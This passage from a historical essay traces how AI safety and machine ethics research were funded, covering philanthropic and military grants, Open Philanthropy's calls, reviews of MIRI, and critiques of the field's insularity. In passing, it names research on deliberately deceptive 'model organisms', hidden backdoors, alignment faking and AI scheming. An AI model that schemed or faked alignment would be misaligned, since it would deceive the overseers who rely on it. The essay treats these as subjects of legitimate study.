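Philanthropy has provided more of the dataset's total funding since 2005 than governments have, although the compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Philanthropic grants come to $415 million, or 54%, against 44% for governments and about 1% for a fund financed by AI companies. The philanthropic figure is incomplete because the compiler recorded only $177 million of Open Philanthropy's grants individually, while the foundation's annual totals add up to about $305 million. Using annual totals for Open Philanthropy and one smaller fund raises the philanthropic total to about $540 million.

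The claim is more plausible for the years since 2023, when nearly all the government entries begin. From 2023 to 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $101 million. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in 2023 and, by its own account, about $50 million in 2024. Even with $40 million for Open Philanthropy's 2025 competition, the two funders' total is less than $240 million, well below the governments' $339 million.

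But the dataset compares budgets with grants. A government announces a programme once and spends the money over several years, while the philanthropists' totals mostly record what they awarded each year. Canada's C$50 million is entered as a single $36.5 million, though it would be $7.3 million a year if spent evenly over five years. Some of the British money will also have gone on the institute's own staff and computers rather than on grants to outside researchers.

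The philanthropic figures have faults too. The dataset lists $24 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, nearly double the $13 million in a narrower count of AI safety grants, probably because the dataset includes the fund's grants for other causes. Estimates of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety that year range from $28 million to $64 million. The compiler also searched recent years more thoroughly than early ones, which makes the growth look steeper. For example, the dataset counts DARPA's GARD program in only one year, though DARPA had started it several years earlier.

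About $128 million of the $339 million in government money was for alignment in the strict sense, through the Alignment Project, Safeguarded AI and the NSF programme. Much of the rest went to institutes that test models, often for abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse. A government can want such tests for national security, whether or not its officials worry about machines pursuing the wrong goals.

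### How long the contrast lasted

Until 2015, with few exceptions, public money funded machine ethics and private money funded AI risk research. The exceptions on the AI risk side were weak. FHI's European grant was for human enhancement, and the European Research Council turned down the Cambridge centre.

Machine ethics was the first of the two fields to draw on the other's funders, in July 2015, when Musk's money reached Rossi, Wallach and the Duke team. The sums were small, however, and the state remained the larger sponsor. OpenAI's $1 million for Duke was less than the Navy had spent on moral competence research in a single year, and the Pentagon was still the main funder when DARPA began its ASIMOV programme in 2024.

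Private donors remained the main funders of alignment research until about 2023. Some public money probably reached it earlier through university laboratories, but no government had a large programme for it. Since about 2023, public and private funders have often paid for the same projects. A researcher with a grant from the Alignment Project, for example, may be funded by both the British government and OpenAI.

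## Did the money decide what was studied?

The Army paid for research on missile strikes, and a foundation that worried about misaligned AI paid for research on it. The funders may have chosen these subjects, or funders and researchers who already wanted the same thing may have found each other. In *Governing Science*, a review of the sociology of science, Gläser and Laudel conclude that hardly anyone has shown how the governance of science, which includes funding, changes the content of research. Some of the studies they reviewed start from a policy and look for its effects. Others start from a piece of research and look for what shaped it, treating funding as one influence among several. The second approach is better for machine ethics and AI risk research, because the founders of both fields had strong convictions of their own.

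A funder can shape research in at least four ways, and different evidence would separate influence from mere agreement in each case:

| How the funder shapes research | Signs of influence | Signs of mere agreement |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses whom to pay | Researchers with other ideas lose, and their work shrinks | The losers carry on much as before |
| It writes the call | Researchers take up a new subject and drop it when the money ends | Officials took the subject from people already working on it |
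| Researchers anticipate its wishes | The same people choose or describe their work differently for different funders | They do the same work whoever pays |
| It decides which groups survive | A group runs out of money while its members still believe in the work | The members give up the work with money in the bank |

Much of this evidence is private. Funders rarely publish rejected proposals, so nobody can systematically compare the winners with the losers.

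### Choosing whom to pay

Open Philanthropy didn't have to tell AI alignment researchers what to study, because it chose people whose views it found congenial. Campos and Schiff describe a shift of power that began in 2015, away from MIRI and towards a group around Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. This group was less pessimistic about making AI safe and expected AI to improve gradually, which would let researchers learn a lot from experiments on existing systems. MIRI's staff thought a sudden leap was likely, in which case those lessons might no longer apply when they were needed. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, so the people who favoured experiments also had the field's largest budget behind them. Campos and Schiff write that the money allowed the foundation to "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels".

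Researchers also influenced what the foundation funded, as in the case of MIRI. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, trace how Karnofsky changed his mind about it. In 2011 he agreed with many of MIRI's most controversial views but would not recommend a grant, because he knew little about AI and few of the people he expected to know better had endorsed its mission. The Future of Life Institute's open letter and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later persuaded him that no established field had the relevant expertise. He could not name anyone who had clearly thought more about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI far less than it gave OpenAI.

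Funders can also choose people before they become researchers. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy credits the mentorship programmes it funds with producing some of the best technical talent in AI safety. One of them, MATS, trains more than 100 people a year. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists career advice, web forums and prize competitions among the ways the field's ideas spread. A student who enters the field through such a programme first encounters the subject in a form that a donor has chosen to support.

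In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argues that effective altruism is driving the research agenda of AI as a whole. The number of papers doesn't support this. A search for AI safety papers found about 3,800 for 2025, a small fraction of what AI researchers publish in a year. Her claim is more convincing for companies, since Open Philanthropy was a major early donor to OpenAI.

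In AI alignment, funders' choice of recipients mattered a great deal because it helped determine which of several existing schools of thought grew, though there is little sign that it created any of them. It mattered less in machine ethics, where most researchers had university posts and could keep writing papers after an agency turned them down.

### What military officials ask for

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied how the US Defense Department words its calls for research. They started with 46,175 calls from the government's grants website and narrowed them down to 9,292 from the Defense Department. After discarding non-PDF files, they had 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

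That is too many to read closely, so they used three computational tools to find the documents worth reading:

- A searchable database let them look up keywords and filter by date or agency.
- A clustering program grouped titles that differed by only a few characters. This picked out programmes that the department reissues every year under nearly the same name.
- A topic model, a statistical method that finds words which tend to occur together, sorted passages into 40 themes.

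The number 40 was partly a matter of judgement. Widder and colleagues did not try to measure how common any theme was. Their conclusions are based on the documents they selected and read.

Widder and colleagues looked most closely at three programmes that the US Department of Defense classes as basic research: MURI, a fellowship for individual professors, and a programme for social scientists. Even in these programmes, officials kept reminding applicants of military needs. The 2024 fellowship call invited "blue sky" research, but the fellowship was also meant to produce new military capabilities and prepare students for defence jobs. In another basic research programme, Army officials suggested that laser sensing could help aim artillery. Widder and colleagues argue that the word "basic" lets researchers think of their work as unconnected to war while they learn to frame problems as the department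 does.

Widder and colleagues also noticed an argument that officials used repeatedly, which they call the "one small problem" caveat. An official praises an existing method, points out that it fails under realistic conditions, and invites proposals to fix it. In 2011, for example, MURI officials objected that game theory describes "emotionless geniuses" rather than "average people with emotions". The Navy's 2012 call to add morality to computer models of the mind, part of the same series, followed this pattern.

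Officials also followed researchers, taking up new techniques shortly after they became popular in universities. In 2017 and 2018 officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning and excluded it from several funding calls. A few years later they wrote as if its spread through the armed forces was inevitable. Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment" because each side adopts some of the other's aims.

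The study's main limitation is that it covers calls, not the research that followed. Calls show what officials hoped to get, but applicants can promise military benefits in a proposal and then spend five years on something else. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that a study of the contracts would add to theirs. They also did not compare the department with other funders, most of which expect proposals to serve their mission in some way.

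The Navy's moral-competence award followed a funding call. ONR had suggested demonstrations with damaged ships and wounded troops, but most of the project's publications were general research on moral judgement and on how people and robots interact.

### Patients, convoys and runaway trains

The examples that machine ethicists used do match their sponsors closely:

| Funder | Researchers | Typical example | Where the right answer comes from |
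|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | The Andersons | A patient refuses treatment | Agreement among ethicists |
| Army Research Office | Arkin | A drone finds a convoy near a hospital | The laws of war and the rules of engagement |
| Office of Naval Research | Scheutz, Malle and Bringsjord | A robot can sacrifice one miner to save four | The norms of a community |
| Future of Life Institute | Conitzer and Sinnott-Armstrong | A computer allocates a donated kidney | Ordinary people's moral judgements |
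| DARPA | The ASIMOV contractors | A drone marks targets close to civilians | The Defense Department's five principles for AI |

This pattern would also appear if each researcher had simply gone to the most suitable funder. The Andersons chose medicine for their own reasons, and there is no sign that anyone at the NSF asked them to.

Arkin is a better test because he changed sponsors. The Army funded his design of software to restrain armed robots, and the NSF later funded his work applying the same ethical architecture to the care of people with Parkinson's disease. This is good evidence that the funder affected what the research was for, although Arkin had brought the idea of ethics to the Army himself.

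The last column of the table matters more than the scenarios. Arkin could take his rules from existing law, so he didn't need to ask whether the law was right or what to do where it gave no answer. Bello at the ONR wanted to know about the cases that rules leave open, so the Navy paid psychologists to find out what people think. He had been publishing on moral machines since 2006, so his call for proposals came partly from within the field. Through their calls, military funders strongly influenced the applications and vocabulary of machine ethics. They had less influence on the underlying ideas, most of which came from researchers.

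### Open Philanthropy's calls

In AI alignment, one funding call visibly changed the mix of research that Open Philanthropy supported. By October 2024, Open Philanthropy had made about $28 million in technical AI safety grants that year. According to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, 68% of this, about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. Most of these grants were related to that call, which was for benchmarks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

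Technical grants for work other than evaluations fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. The analyst who compiled these figures worried that the field would learn exactly when dangerous systems appeared but be unable to stop anyone from building them. The figures are approximate because the analyst classified most grants by their names alone and expected to have made mistakes.

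The $19 million does not show that the foundation wanted evaluations most, because one successful call for proposals can dominate a year's grants when a foundation is short of staff. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants there, told another critic that the foundation had too few staff to make such grants and had struggled to hire more. For a time, Ajeya Cotra had been the only person working mainly on technical research projects. Favaloro also said that when the staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

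Not every recipient had to change direction. Princeton University received a grant of $1,045,620 for a benchmark that tests how well AI agents write software. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, the forum user defun (2024) pointed out that at least two of the call's recipients were professors developing agents themselves. They already had a reason to want better tests, so the foundation may have paid for work they would have done in some form anyway.

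In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in a much broader call for technical research. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million. The staff listed 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, marking their favourites with a star and the areas where they would be hardest to convince with a dagger:

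| Group | Areas | Starred | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding inputs or situations that make a model misbehave | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Studying deception and other sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Understanding what happens inside a model | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicting behaviour from theory or a model's structure | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Conceptual work, and new plans for aligning superintelligent machines | 2 | 0 | 2 |
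| Total | 21 | 8 | 3 |

Six of the eight stars are in the first two groups, where researchers mostly test existing models. Both areas in the last group, which is closest to what MIRI and FHI used to do, have a dagger. The staff encouraged applicants to avoid the daggered areas if they had a choice.

Elsewhere in the call, the foundation said it expected many current safety techniques to fail once machines greatly surpassed people, and that solving this would take fundamental research, so it was not hostile to theory as such. The high bar may reflect how hard it is to judge an entirely new plan before anyone has tried it. But the staff admitted that their list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". A few people's expertise therefore helped set the priorities of a $40 million competition.

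The foundation openly wanted to change what people worked on. It invited applications from researchers who had "barely thought about" the listed areas, and noted that many others had successfully moved into safety research. As with the Defense Department's calls, the text cannot show how many moved because of the money. The benchmark call is stronger evidence because grants followed it. In AI alignment, writing the call is the best supported of the four ways to influence research.

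### Guessing what a funder wants

Researchers can also adjust what they study before a funder has said anything to them. Taillandier and colleagues interviewed a computer science professor who had decided not to work on AI safety. He thought a better person might spend more time on it, but "if I did, I would stop getting funding", and he could then support fewer students. No funder had rejected him, and his research record would show no trace of AI safety. This is only one interview, but if other professors reasoned the same way, ordinary research funding kept people out of AI safety without any official opposing it.

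The professor gave up a whole subject, but in most of the other known cases people adapted less. FHI's researchers fitted their own questions around a European project on human enhancement, a subject that already interested some of them. Rensselaer and Tufts differed in how openly they mentioned war when they announced the Navy's award. This suggests the two universities had different audiences in mind, but we can't infer from it how their researchers spent their time.

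Private funders invite this kind of adjustment as much as military ones do. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its two main worries, which were AI agents about as capable as people and machines far more capable than people. A computer scientist who studies how to make models robust can easily write a paragraph about either. The foundation had already worried about this kind of relabelling in 2017.

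When researchers relabel their work to suit a funder, the funder has less influence than its list of grants suggests. The professor's decision doesn't appear in any list of grants. Researchers in both fields probably often anticipated what funders wanted, but the evidence is mainly what a few people have said about themselves, which isn't enough to show that anticipation changed the direction of either field.

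### Why MIRI gave up its mathematics

MIRI's best-known research, called agent foundations, used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner would make decisions. By the early 2020s, most alignment researchers were running experiments on large neural networks instead. In 2024 MIRI closed its agent foundations team and turned to communications and policy. At first sight, funders seem to have given the group too little money.

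MIRI's finances don't support that. MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. That implies spending of a little under $8 million a year, more than four times its 2016 budget. After a major research effort in 2020 and 2021 failed, its leaders came to believe that the research would not produce results in time.

The decision also made MIRI's income less certain. It did not know how many of the donors who had paid for its alignment research in 2019 would support public campaigning, though it thought the new strategy might be easier to fund. An organisation that only followed its donors would have asked them first. On this evidence, MIRI abandoned its mathematical research by its own choice, though donors had helped make the experimental approach dominant.

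Money mattered more to the mathematicians themselves. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been unemployed for a little over a month and had not yet found a new source of income. He had spent much of the first half of the year dealing with MIRI's decision, and later applying for grants and looking for work. He still believed in the research. A comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter suggested that the team might find money more easily on its own, from donors who disliked MIRI's politics. But MIRI had invented the approach and then given up on it, which is unlikely to have encouraged new donors.

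Many researchers outside ordinary university posts also depended on their funders, as the collapse of the FTX Future Fund showed. FHI was an exception, since it closed with money it could not spend. In machine ethics, the Andersons could carry on between NSF grants because their universities employed them. Funding therefore did much to determine who could continue in AI risk research, but less in machine ethics, where losing a grant usually meant a smaller project.

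### Ideas before money, papers without grants

Funders don't appear to have invented these subjects, because researchers usually chose them before the money came. The Andersons, Bello, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had all taken up their subjects before the grants and gifts that might seem to explain their choices.

The order of events makes it unlikely that funders gave either field its central question. This evidence is limited, though, because researchers can start on a subject in the hope of a grant, and one person's idea may go nowhere without money.

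The link between money and research seems even weaker in later figures. The compiler of the 2026 dataset on AI safety also counted papers by area. Papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The dataset contains only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, which has about 37 times as many papers as that amount would fund at the field's average number of papers per dollar.

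Work on learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew from 25 papers to 1,777 over the same four years, though the dataset contains no grants dedicated to it. Annual grants for governance, by contrast, rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, but the number of papers did not grow as fast.

Interpretability still costs money. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. The companies paid for this work out of their own budgets, which do not appear in a list of grants. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, also raised $50 million from investors, and the dataset keeps investments separate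 from grants.

The comparison has other faults. The compiler found papers by searching for keywords, so a new name for an old subject can look like sudden growth. A grant for an organisation's general costs may pay for interpretability without having the word in its title. Governance specialists often write reports and advise officials, which a count of scientific papers misses.

The mismatch shows that grants are a poor guide to what people study, but money could still be important because companies had their own reasons to pay for research. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers first developed learning from human feedback as a safety technique, and that it also made chatbots more helpful. When a method improves a product, companies have a reason to fund it themselves, so it doesn't need philanthropic money for long.

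### What neither side paid for

Delaney and colleagues also looked for safety research that companies were neglecting and had little reason to take up. They identified three subjects:

- Multi-agent safety deals with risks that arise when AI systems interact. They found no papers on it.
- "Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned so that they can study them. There was one paper.
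- Safety by design means building systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs. There were two papers.

Donors and governments have at least noticed these gaps, since each of the three subjects has found an outside funder. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Eugene Vinitsky $150,974 for research on how AI systems can adapt quickly and safely to new teams. Two of the areas that Open Philanthropy starred in 2025, hidden backdoors and models that only pretend to be aligned, involve making model organisms. Britain's ARIA has a programme on mathematical guarantees of safety.

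Some other subjects got little money from either the agencies that funded machine ethics or the donors who funded AI risk research. One is the harm that ordinary software does through bias and discrimination, such as when a bank's software unfairly turns people down. A separate AI ethics movement took up this subject, and Campos and Schiff distinguish that movement from the philanthropists' work on extreme risks. The subject also fell outside the main projects in machine ethics, which dealt with what a robot should do in a dilemma. The lack of grants does not show that researchers weren't interested, since some may have applied and been rejected without anyone hearing of it.

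Widder and colleagues complain that defence funding draws public money away from alternatives to military force, such as diplomacy and de-escalation. The early donors to AI risk research did little to make up for this, although the Future of Life Institute paid for work on human control of weapons.

The most surprising gap in funding lies between the two fields, in research on which moral principles general-purpose AI systems should follow. These systems now advise people on moral questions, so somebody has to choose the principles. Musk's 2015 competition paid for a little of this research, but none of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas in 2025 was about it. DARPA's ASIMOV programme covers only weapons. OpenAI's grant to Duke is one of the few that come close to funding such work.

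AI companies do much of this work themselves. Anthropic, for example, developed Constitutional AI, a method in which a model checks its own answers against a written list of principles and is trained on the results. Anthropic also wrote the principles for its own models.

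## Did the source of money add to or take from each field's credibility?

The source of money had a mixed effect on the credibility of both fields, partly because academics, governments and the public look for different things. An academic who sees an NSF grant on a colleague's CV will usually assume that experts approved the work, while a gift from Peter Thiel shows only that Thiel wanted to pay for it. On that basis alone, public money would have made machine ethics respectable and private money would have kept AI risk research on the margins.

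### What federal grants did for machine ethics

The Andersons' NSF grants were weaker evidence of approval than they seemed. The first came from a program that did not require outside review, and the same official oversaw all three. The Navy's award came from a real competition, although officials made the final decision there too.

The grants created few university posts. The Andersons, Arkin, Scheutz, Malle and Bringsjord already had posts, so the money mostly helped younger researchers. The Army paid for three of Arkin's graduate students, and Gordon Briggs went from Scheutz's laboratory to a research job with the Navy.

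The military's name attracted journalists. Its involvement was much of the news in Tucker's 2014 article, "Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals". Military sponsorship also gave researchers a chance to be heard in defence policy. Arkin spoke to an Army Science Board study of armed ground robots, and Lin and colleagues advised the Navy directly. But there is little public evidence that officials changed their plans as a result.

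Computer scientists outside machine ethics did not necessarily notice the field. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, pointed out that the leading AI textbook spent three and a half pages on AI risk and "friendly" AI but ignored machine ethics, which he called older, more prestigious and vastly larger. He was defending MIRI at the time, and one textbook mainly reflects the interests of its writers, who in this case included Stuart Russell. Still, the book covered MIRI's ideas and left out machine ethics, even though machine ethics had federal grants and MIRI did not.

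MIRI's staff also used the older field's name, machine ethics. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued that human values are too complex to specify easily, and recommended basing a machine ethics on what people would want under ideal conditions. Their chapter appeared in an academic volume co-edited by James Moor, a founder of the field.

### What military sponsorship cost

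Sharkey's and Asaro's main objections to the ethical governor did not depend on who paid for it. The Army's sponsorship also raised the suspicion that research on restraining armed robots would make it easier to introduce them. Arkin accepted that risk because he hoped robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

Sharkey criticized the Navy's project, which used mostly medical examples, more mildly. He worried chiefly that it might later be used in weapons. A philosopher whom DARPA had turned down ridiculed the agency's choice of arms manufacturers for ASIMOV.

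These critics distrusted the sponsor's purposes more than the researchers' findings. Other researchers do not seem to have thought less of the work because of its funding. The Navy-funded study of runaway trains won its conference award, and Arkin later won NSF funding. It is unknown whether the public trusted the research less because the military funded it. Arkin surveyed people about armed robots, not about who should pay to study them.

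### GiveWell's first look at MIRI

MIRI's donors had no review panel to rely on. Some people asked GiveWell, the charity evaluator, for its opinion. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, wrote in its *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not consider MIRI a strong opportunity for donors.

Below the post, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later worked at FHI, debated tiny chances of enormous benefits. Beckstead compared donating to voting. In some American states a single vote has about a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet few people think voting is foolish. He estimated that reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth 70 million lives, counting only people already alive, so a one-in-10-million chance of achieving that reduction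 would be worth seven lives.

Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers, but he had no idea how likely MIRI was to succeed. He compared donating under that uncertainty to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. Beckstead answered that people can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it exceeds some low threshold. Karnofsky could not find a threshold he was comfortable with for MIRI's success.

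The disagreement was over whether any evidence supported a minimum estimate. Good results or the approval of independent experts might have provided it. Jaan Tallinn offered some evidence the next year, in an exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published. He quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, as saying that developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right", but Karnofsky was not persuaded.

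### "Withholding funds"

In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of MIRI on LessWrong, the website its supporters read. He had three main objections to its ideas:

1. Suppose MIRI designed a superhuman machine and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people agreed that its goals were safe. Karnofsky still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.
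2. MIRI assumed that the machine would be an "agent", which acts to achieve a goal. Most software is a "tool". Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and a person decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought that a very capable tool would be much safer and could help people design a safe agent.
3. He also put at over 90% the chance that MIRI's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant for the machines people actually built.

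Karnofsky then looked for signs that MIRI's staff were unusually capable, such as commercial success, prestigious awards or the backing of impressive people. Supporters had mentioned Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Karnofsky found no public statement by either man agreeing with MIRI's specific views, and he had the impression that both disagreed with those views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while MIRI expected advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. Thiel's gifts kept MIRI running, but they did not convince Karnofsky that MIRI was right.

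He concluded that "withholding funds" would probably serve MIRI's mission better than donating. He suggested that people who cared about human extinction could put their money in a charitable account until a better organisation came along. He was also troubled by the 2009 theft, which had cost MIRI more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Muehlhauser conceded that MIRI had often been badly run and vague in its arguments, and that it lacked impressive endorsements, though he said it had not tried very hard to get them. In the comments on the critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled phoning MIRI's advisers when he became director. Most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice.

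Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky did not concede the argument about tools. Yudkowsky argued that the mathematics is not much easier to get right for a safe tool than for a safe agent. Muehlhauser added that agents are more powerful, so even if six teams built only tools, a seventh might build an agent. His point has held up well, since AI companies now compete to sell agents.

Yudkowsky also wrote that he had known he could not run MIRI, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. By his account, it lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because it had enough funding to take risks. A funder that demanded results might have stopped paying before then. Whether that would have been a loss depends on what one thinks of MIRI's later work.

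In the discussion of Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky answered that the broader an organisation's mission, the more impressive the organisation needs to be. MIRI's supporters were easier to satisfy, and two readers responded to Muehlhauser by giving $3,000 and $1,100. Karnofsky's critique did MIRI no visible financial harm. MIRI's income rose by nearly three-quarters in 2012, though the sale of its yearly conference may account for part of that.

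### Twelve reviewers for five pieces of research

By 2016 Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy and had come to think hardly anyone had considered the problem more carefully than MIRI's staff. He and his colleagues still found MIRI's research hard to judge, so they organised their own version of peer review.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its five most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, with a preference for work by newer staff. Four of the foundation's technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, assessed the quality of the work and its relevance to AI risk. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student helped assess MIRI's progress.

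Four of the five results dealt with "logical uncertainty". For example, someone who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of pi can reasonably give each digit a one-in-ten chance, even though the answer is fixed. MIRI wanted to know how a machine should assign such probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check.

| Subject | Outside reviewers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that reason about programs like themselves | 1 | Technically impressive |
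| Approximate answers to hard calculations | 2 | Very mixed |
| Consistent probabilities for mathematical statements | 2 | Not trivial, but unimpressive |
| Learning when feedback may arrive very late | 2 | Not trivial, but unimpressive |
| "Logical induction", a general method for logical uncertainty | 0 | Still unpublished and confidential |

After discussions with its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output of this MIRI research to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. There was strong agreement that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced world-changing AI within 20 years. That judgement now looks sound, because today's most capable systems use deep learning and MIRI gave up this line of research in 2024.

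MIRI's work had 12 reviewers, twice as many as the average NSF proposal in 2004. But the people who judged its relevance were close to the field, and some were close to MIRI. Christiano had collaborated with its researchers. Daniel Dewey, the program officer who spent about 100 hours studying its plans, had once been a research associate there. The outside academics were there to judge progress, while donors mainly wanted to know whether the work would make AI safer.

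MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not the work was good, unless they had much more time for discussion. This made the reviews harder to interpret, since they could mean either that the research was weak or that it was too unfamiliar for outsiders to appreciate quickly.

### Why MIRI got $500,000 anyway

Because of these doubts, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Like an NSF program officer, the foundation treated its reviewers' opinions as advice.

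The foundation funded MIRI partly because it did not fully trust its own verdict. Christiano had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. If he was right, the research could be very valuable, and traditional funders were unlikely to pay for it. The foundation also wanted to reward MIRI for writing about how to give machines the right values as early as 2001, and to compensate its staff for their time on the review.

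MIRI (2016) announced the money as its largest grant to date. In its own account, Open Philanthropy, one of MIRI's largest funders, said it believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. Some were reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. In the foundation's view, then, MIRI had damaged its own credibility and that of the subject, regardless of where its money came from.

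A year later the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) gives two main reasons. First, a leading machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, and the foundation had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Second, the foundation had made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

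Most of the foundation's advisers still leaned towards scepticism. One reviewer could make so much difference because so few people were both qualified and willing to judge the work. The foundation's second reason shows that it expected others to treat its grants as a verdict on quality, much as academics treat NSF grants.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years. Three years earlier, a group that included eight outside academics had assessed MIRI. This time the investigator was the "Committee for Effective Altruism Support", named after the movement that MIRI belonged to.

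### The charge of insularity

Critics have argued that AI safety as a whole became closed in this way, with the same people funding, doing and judging the research. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, and her colleagues studied how the field keeps itself going. They examined its epistemic culture, meaning the values and habits by which it decides what counts as knowledge, in web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

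They concluded that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people worried about human extinction, had merged into one community in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. They describe an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a technology company and keeps up with safety research on the community's forums. Grants from the FTX Future Fund strengthened this network, which survived the fund's collapse.

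Ahmed and colleagues chose to examine one community in depth and did not examine parallel ones. Their study therefore cannot establish whether AI safety is more closed than other fields, or whether its donors made it so.

In July 2023, soon after the British government put £100 million into an AI taskforce, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made a related complaint in *Science*. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, they argued that the field's technical agenda was inadequate because it left out the social systems in which people use AI. Campos and Schiff quote their description of the field as a "near-monoculture" and attribute this partly to the culture that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. The year before, Timnit Gebru had called effective altruism's brand of AI safety dangerous.

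Critics also object to how the field draws its boundaries. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition under which AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include a study of a biased hiring program. They argue that the field's researchers and organisations often talk as if AI safety were narrower than this and centred on catastrophes from future systems.

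### Complaints from inside

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from within effective altruism. In 2025 the head of an advocacy group that lobbied the US Congress looked up the careers of staff who made AI safety grants at five large funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. None appeared to have made grants at a traditional foundation. One had spent a decade in a senior fundraising post at ordinary charities, but raising money takes different skills from making grants.

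The critic had spent five years helping to run competitions for US homelessness grants, where applicants knew in advance how many points each achievement was worth. A housing programme could earn up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing the apartments it had promised. AI safety funders, by contrast, judged most policy applications informally, and the critic had never learned what donors expected of the advocacy group.

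The critic had a personal stake in the argument, and it is easier to award points for apartments than for a smaller chance of catastrophe. The critic admitted this, and suggested that funders could write down their criteria and explain any exceptions, which would at least let outsiders see why one project won and another lost. The NSF's published criteria do this in general terms.

Others worry about how the field checks its findings. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a 2025 paper on whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue their own goals. The paper compared this research to studies of ape language 50 years earlier, in which scientists read too much into what the animals did. It also pointed out that a small, close-knit group of researchers wrote most of the papers on scheming, with the same names appearing on multiple papers.

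Many safety researchers also stay away from the conferences where outsiders would review their work. The computer scientist David Krueger asked some of them why, and one answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Another reason is that conferences are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when models change so quickly.

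Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its article names that funder as part of the problem, so dependence on the money has not stopped all criticism.

### Would other money have made the field more open?

The usual defence is that nobody else would pay. Transformer reports that federal agencies still have limited interest in alignment research, and the early difficulties FHI and the Cambridge centre had with academic funders also support this defence. Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, traces the movement's uniformity to a time when few people took advanced AI seriously, and those who did shared unusual views and had very few funders to approach. On this account, the movement was already a small circle before most of the money arrived.

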